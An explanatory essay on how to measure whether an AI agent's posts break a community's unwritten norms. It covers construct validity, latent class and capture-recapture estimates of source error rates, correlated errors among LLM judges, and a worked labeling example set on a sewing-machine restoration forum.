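Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders, so arrests partly measure policing. Using moderators' removals to measure norm breaches has the same weakness, because removals partly depend on which posts moderators check.

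Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this way of thinking to evaluations of generative AI. They separate four levels, which for norm labels would be:

1. The background concept, a loose idea such as "breaking an unwritten norm".
2. The systematized concept, an explicit definition. This is the label's target, such as "most regular members would disapprove".
3. The instruments, such as the question put to raters or the judge's prompt.
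4. The measurements, which are the labels themselves.

They argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from a loose idea to the tools for measuring it, which leaves raters to decide for themselves what to measure. Writing the definition down first avoids this and lets a forum's members object to the definition without understanding how the judge works.

Both papers list convergent validity, which means that measures of the same thing should agree, as one of several kinds of evidence for validity. Park and colleagues' data allow a partial check. Comments that their raters called breaches had an average vote score of 7.32 on Reddit in 2016 and 2017, compared with 10.27 for comments in general. Votes and ratings therefore agreed, but only weakly, and the breaches drew just as many direct replies as other comments. This may be partly because moderators had left these breaches up, so they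 were probably milder than the ones moderators removed.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". For example, two scores based on arrests will agree with each other however the police choose whom to arrest. A model judge trained on a subreddit's removals will likewise tend to agree with the subreddit's word filter, even when the filter is wrong.

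Labels should also have discriminant validity, meaning that they don't track something other than norm violations too closely. If an evaluator's labels match toxicity scores almost perfectly, they probably measure toxicity. Raters judging agents may simply be marking down long replies or prose that sounds machine-written, which is worth checking.

Predictive validity is how well the labels predict outcomes that the evaluator didn't use to produce them. Suppose raters label 200 of an agent's posts within an hour of posting, before anyone has reacted. A month later, members or moderators have sanctioned 30 of the 50 posts labeled "breach" and 15 of the 150 labeled "no breach". Those rates, 60% and 10%, would be good evidence that the labels capture something the community acts on, but rates of 12% and 10% would not. The evaluator should compare the two rates rather than expect every breach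 to draw a sanction.

Labels that pass these checks can still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach describe construct validity as "always a matter of degree".

### Estimating errors without an answer key

To correct a source's errors, the evaluator needs to know how common they are, but unwritten norms come with no known correct labels to compare against. Doctors have a similar problem with diseases for which no test is perfect. One solution is a latent class model, which uses the results of several imperfect tests on the same people. The true condition is "latent", or unobserved, and fitting the model estimates the error rates that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. Dawid-Skene estimation applies the same approach to raters.

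Suppose an evaluator has moderators' decisions, a panel's verdicts and a model judge's verdicts on the same 1,000 acts. If their errors are independent, the share of acts that the panel (P) and judge (J) flag but the moderators (M) don't is

π × (1 − Se_M) × Se_P × Se_J + (1 − π) × Sp_M × (1 − Sp_P) × (1 − Sp_J)

Here π is the share of acts that are breaches, Se is a source's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Three sources can produce eight combinations of verdicts, each with its own equation. Because the eight shares must add up to 1, only seven of the equations are independent, just enough to find the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and π). Two sources would give only three independent equations for five unknowns. The evaluator also has to assume that the sources do better than chance, because the equations alone don't determine which group of acts contains the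 breaches.

Suppose the model estimates that 10% of the acts are breaches. It also estimates that moderators catch 40% of breaches and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable acts, that the panel catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, and that the judge catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. The table shows some combinations of their verdicts.

| Who flags the act | Acts out of 1,000 | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
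| All three | 22 | Over 99% |
| Panel and judge | 38 | 88% |
| Moderators only | 10 | 24% |
| Judge only | 93 | 9% |
| Nobody | 765 | 0.5% |

Moderators seldom flag acceptable acts, but an act that only they flag is probably not a breach, because the panel or the judge would usually have flagged a real breach too.

All this depends on the errors being independent given the truth. Once we know whether an act is a breach, knowing one source's verdict must not help us predict another's. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain why this often fails in medicine. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so the tests tend to be right or wrong together. Similarly, every source is more likely to catch a slur than a misplaced thank-you.

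Sources that work alike also share false alarms. If the panel and the judge both mistake a forum's deadpan humor for insults, the model uses their agreement to label the jokes as breaches and counts them as ones the moderators missed. The model divides the acts in whatever way best explains the verdicts, which may not separate breaches from acceptable acts.

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 patients, 1,000 times for each set-up. Wrongly assuming that the tests were independent biased the estimated error rates. Treating one test as perfect when it missed about a third of infections also biased them, making the other tests' specificity look at least 10% too low. An evaluator who treats moderators' decisions as the truth makes the same mistake. Keddie and colleagues recommend using a model that allows for dependence even when researchers aren't sure there is any, because it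 reduces precision only slightly.

Adding more model judges may not help much, because their errors tend to coincide. *JABER* (2026) notes that judges can share biases about length and the order of answers. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that nine judges can be only as informative as two independent ones. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, this would happen if the correlation between any two judges' errors were about 0.44. Asking one judge repeatedly can be even worse. In one test in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest model accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected, so a majority vote over its repeated answers would usually repeat the mistake.

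If judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone can't narrow down how common breaches are. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this by noting that the same verdicts could have come from judges whose answers are unrelated to the truth, in which case any breach rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data.

Human-checked labels narrow the range of possible rates. In data that Chen and colleagues reanalyzed, GPT-4 labeled 56.2% of 1,000 responses toxic. Compared with expert labels, it caught 79.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the non-toxic ones. If it catches at least 79.5%, the toxic share can't be above 0.562 / 0.795, or 71%. If it wrongly flags at most 12.9%, the share can't be below (0.562 − 0.129) / 0.871, or 50%. Allowing for sampling error in those checks widens the range to 47–74%. The experts'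 own figure was 65%.

The data also included verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and the much less accurate Claude-2. If the researchers had saved only how many models flagged each response, the range would have been 35% to 73%, even before allowing for sampling error. An evaluator should therefore record which source gave which verdict, not just the total.

Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates, when calculated against a human's labels, measure its agreement with that human rather than its accuracy. Known human error rates can be used to correct for this, but the correction again assumes that the human's errors and the judge's are independent.

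### Counting the breaches that nobody noticed

With only two sources, an evaluator can still use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many breaches both missed, provided that neither source raises false alarms. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and it works for any search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

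Suppose moderators flag 40 of an agent's acts as breaches. A panel looks through all the same acts without knowing what the moderators decided and flags 60, of which 30 are also on the moderators' list. The panel found 30 of the moderators' 40 breaches, or 75%. If it found 75% of all breaches, its 60 must come from a total of 80:

N = (40 × 60) / 30 = 80

Together the two lists contain 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 different acts, so 10 of the estimated 80 are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 70 to 90, accounting only for chance error.

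The estimate is too low if both sources tend to detect the same conspicuous acts. Suppose there are 100 breaches, half of them conspicuous.

| | Breaches | Moderators flag | Panel flags | Both flag | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 35 | 40 | 28 | 3 |
| Inconspicuous | 50 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 80, but the two sources have missed 30 breaches instead of 10. Applying the formula to each row separately gives 50 and 50, which is correct. The evaluator can therefore improve the estimate by separating types of conduct, such as insults and off-topic replies. Some error will remain, because some insults are subtler than others. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a method that gives a lower bound on whooping cough cases, because surveillance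 was likely to miss milder ones. If there are no false alarms, an evaluator should usually treat the 80 as a lower bound too.

False alarms push the estimate up. If 10 of the panel's 60 flags are mistakes that the moderators didn't share, the correct calculation is 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67.

The way the evaluator collects the lists can also bias the estimate. If panel members can see what moderators removed, they will tend to flag the same acts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If the panel works from an archive that lacks many removed posts, the overlap is too small and the estimate too large. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that independence can't be tested directly with only two sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends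 at least three. Members' reports could be the third source, but moderators often act on reports, so the two are unlikely to be independent.

### Labeling one post from start to finish

Suppose an agent, identified as an AI in its profile, takes part in a forum for people who restore old sewing machines. A member posts photographs of a machine under "Finished projects" and writes "Done at last!" The agent replies politely with an accurate list of four faults. To decide whether this reply broke an unwritten norm, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

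The evaluator first writes down the fact that each label will record: "Most regular members would have disapproved of this agent's reply when it was posted." A regular member is anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past year.

**2. The evaluator samples the acts.** The agent posted 2,000 replies that month, and members reported or moderators removed 40 of them. The evaluator takes all 40 and a random 200 of the other 1,960. The random sample includes the list of faults, which nobody reported. Each act in this sample represents 9.8 acts (1,960 / 200).

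Random sampling works here because breaches are fairly common. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers cases where only about one visible post in 1,000 is a violation. An evaluator would then have to read about 25,000 posts to get the standard error down to 20% of the estimate. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily would reduce the number of posts to read, as long as the evaluator knows each post's chance of selection and weights the posts accordingly.

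For context, raters get the thread up to the agent's reply, the section's description, the agent's profile and recent history, and the five latest cases in which someone pointed out faults in a finished project. They don't see how anyone responded to the agent.

**4. Collect verdicts separately.** Nobody sees anyone else's answer, and the evaluator records who gave each one.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
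| Posted rules | The only relevant rule says "Be constructive", which the reply arguably was |
| Moderation record | No report and no removal |
| Members' reactions | Two upvotes, and one reply saying "Tough crowd" |
| Three moderators, asked privately | All would leave it up |
| Twenty randomly chosen regulars | 16 disapprove, and 17 think most regulars would |
| Model judge from a different family than the agent | No breach, because the reply was polite and accurate |

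**5. Assign the label.** The panel measures the target directly, so the evaluator bases the label on its answers and uses the other sources as checks. With 20 raters, 15 votes for "breach" put the 95% interval for the share of all regulars who would say the same above 50%. The evaluator therefore decides in advance that 15 or more such votes mean "breach", 5 or fewer mean "no breach", and anything between means "contested". If important context is missing, or more than a few raters say they can't judge, the label is "unknown".

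The list of faults gets 16 votes, so its label is "breach". The moderators' answers don't contradict this, because moderators would leave up many things that members dislike. If the target had been "moderators would remove it", the label would be "no breach". The judge's answer is an error, however, and the evaluator can try telling the judge that regulars don't criticize finished projects unless someone asks.

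**6. Report the results by source.** Suppose the panel's verdicts on all 240 acts are as follows.

| | Breach | Contested | Unknown | No breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reported or removed acts | 24 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 200 randomly chosen other acts | 10 | 8 | 4 | 178 |
| Estimate for all 2,000 acts | 122 | 82 | 41 | 1,754 |

The estimated breach rate is 6.1%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 10% for sampling error. Counting every contested and unknown act as a breach would raise the rate to about 12%. Checking only the reported and removed acts would have found 24 breaches, a fifth of the estimated total. The report should give these figures alongside the moderators' and the judge's counts, so that readers who want to measure something else can use the figures they need.

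The panel is the main expense. If twenty people each judge 240 acts, they make 4,800 judgments. At two minutes per judgment and $15 an hour, that costs $2,400, not counting the work of recruiting regulars.

### Which steps have researchers tested?

The method with the strongest support is to sample acts that nobody reported. Park and colleagues did this on Reddit, but only for human members and for norms that most of the site shares.

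Chen and colleagues showed the benefit of recording each source's verdict, though only on one set of toxicity labels. Capture-recapture and latent class models have long been used to count deaths and diseases, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a closer use, in which two inspectors check the same products. Methods for handling dependent errors are still under development. For example, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative on simulated data because existing models are hard to implement.

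Because a judge's error rates can differ between agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities, and reporting a range when the calibration data don't cover the agent being evaluated. The argument is mathematical, and the paper leaves testing the protocol on real evaluations with live judges to future work.

The rest is a reasoned proposal, including choosing the label's source according to the target, the cut-offs of 15 and 5 votes, and the rule for "unknown". Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on an agent in a live community. In a useful first trial, two teams would label the same agent's posts with separate panels, then compare their labels with each other and with the sanctions that followed.
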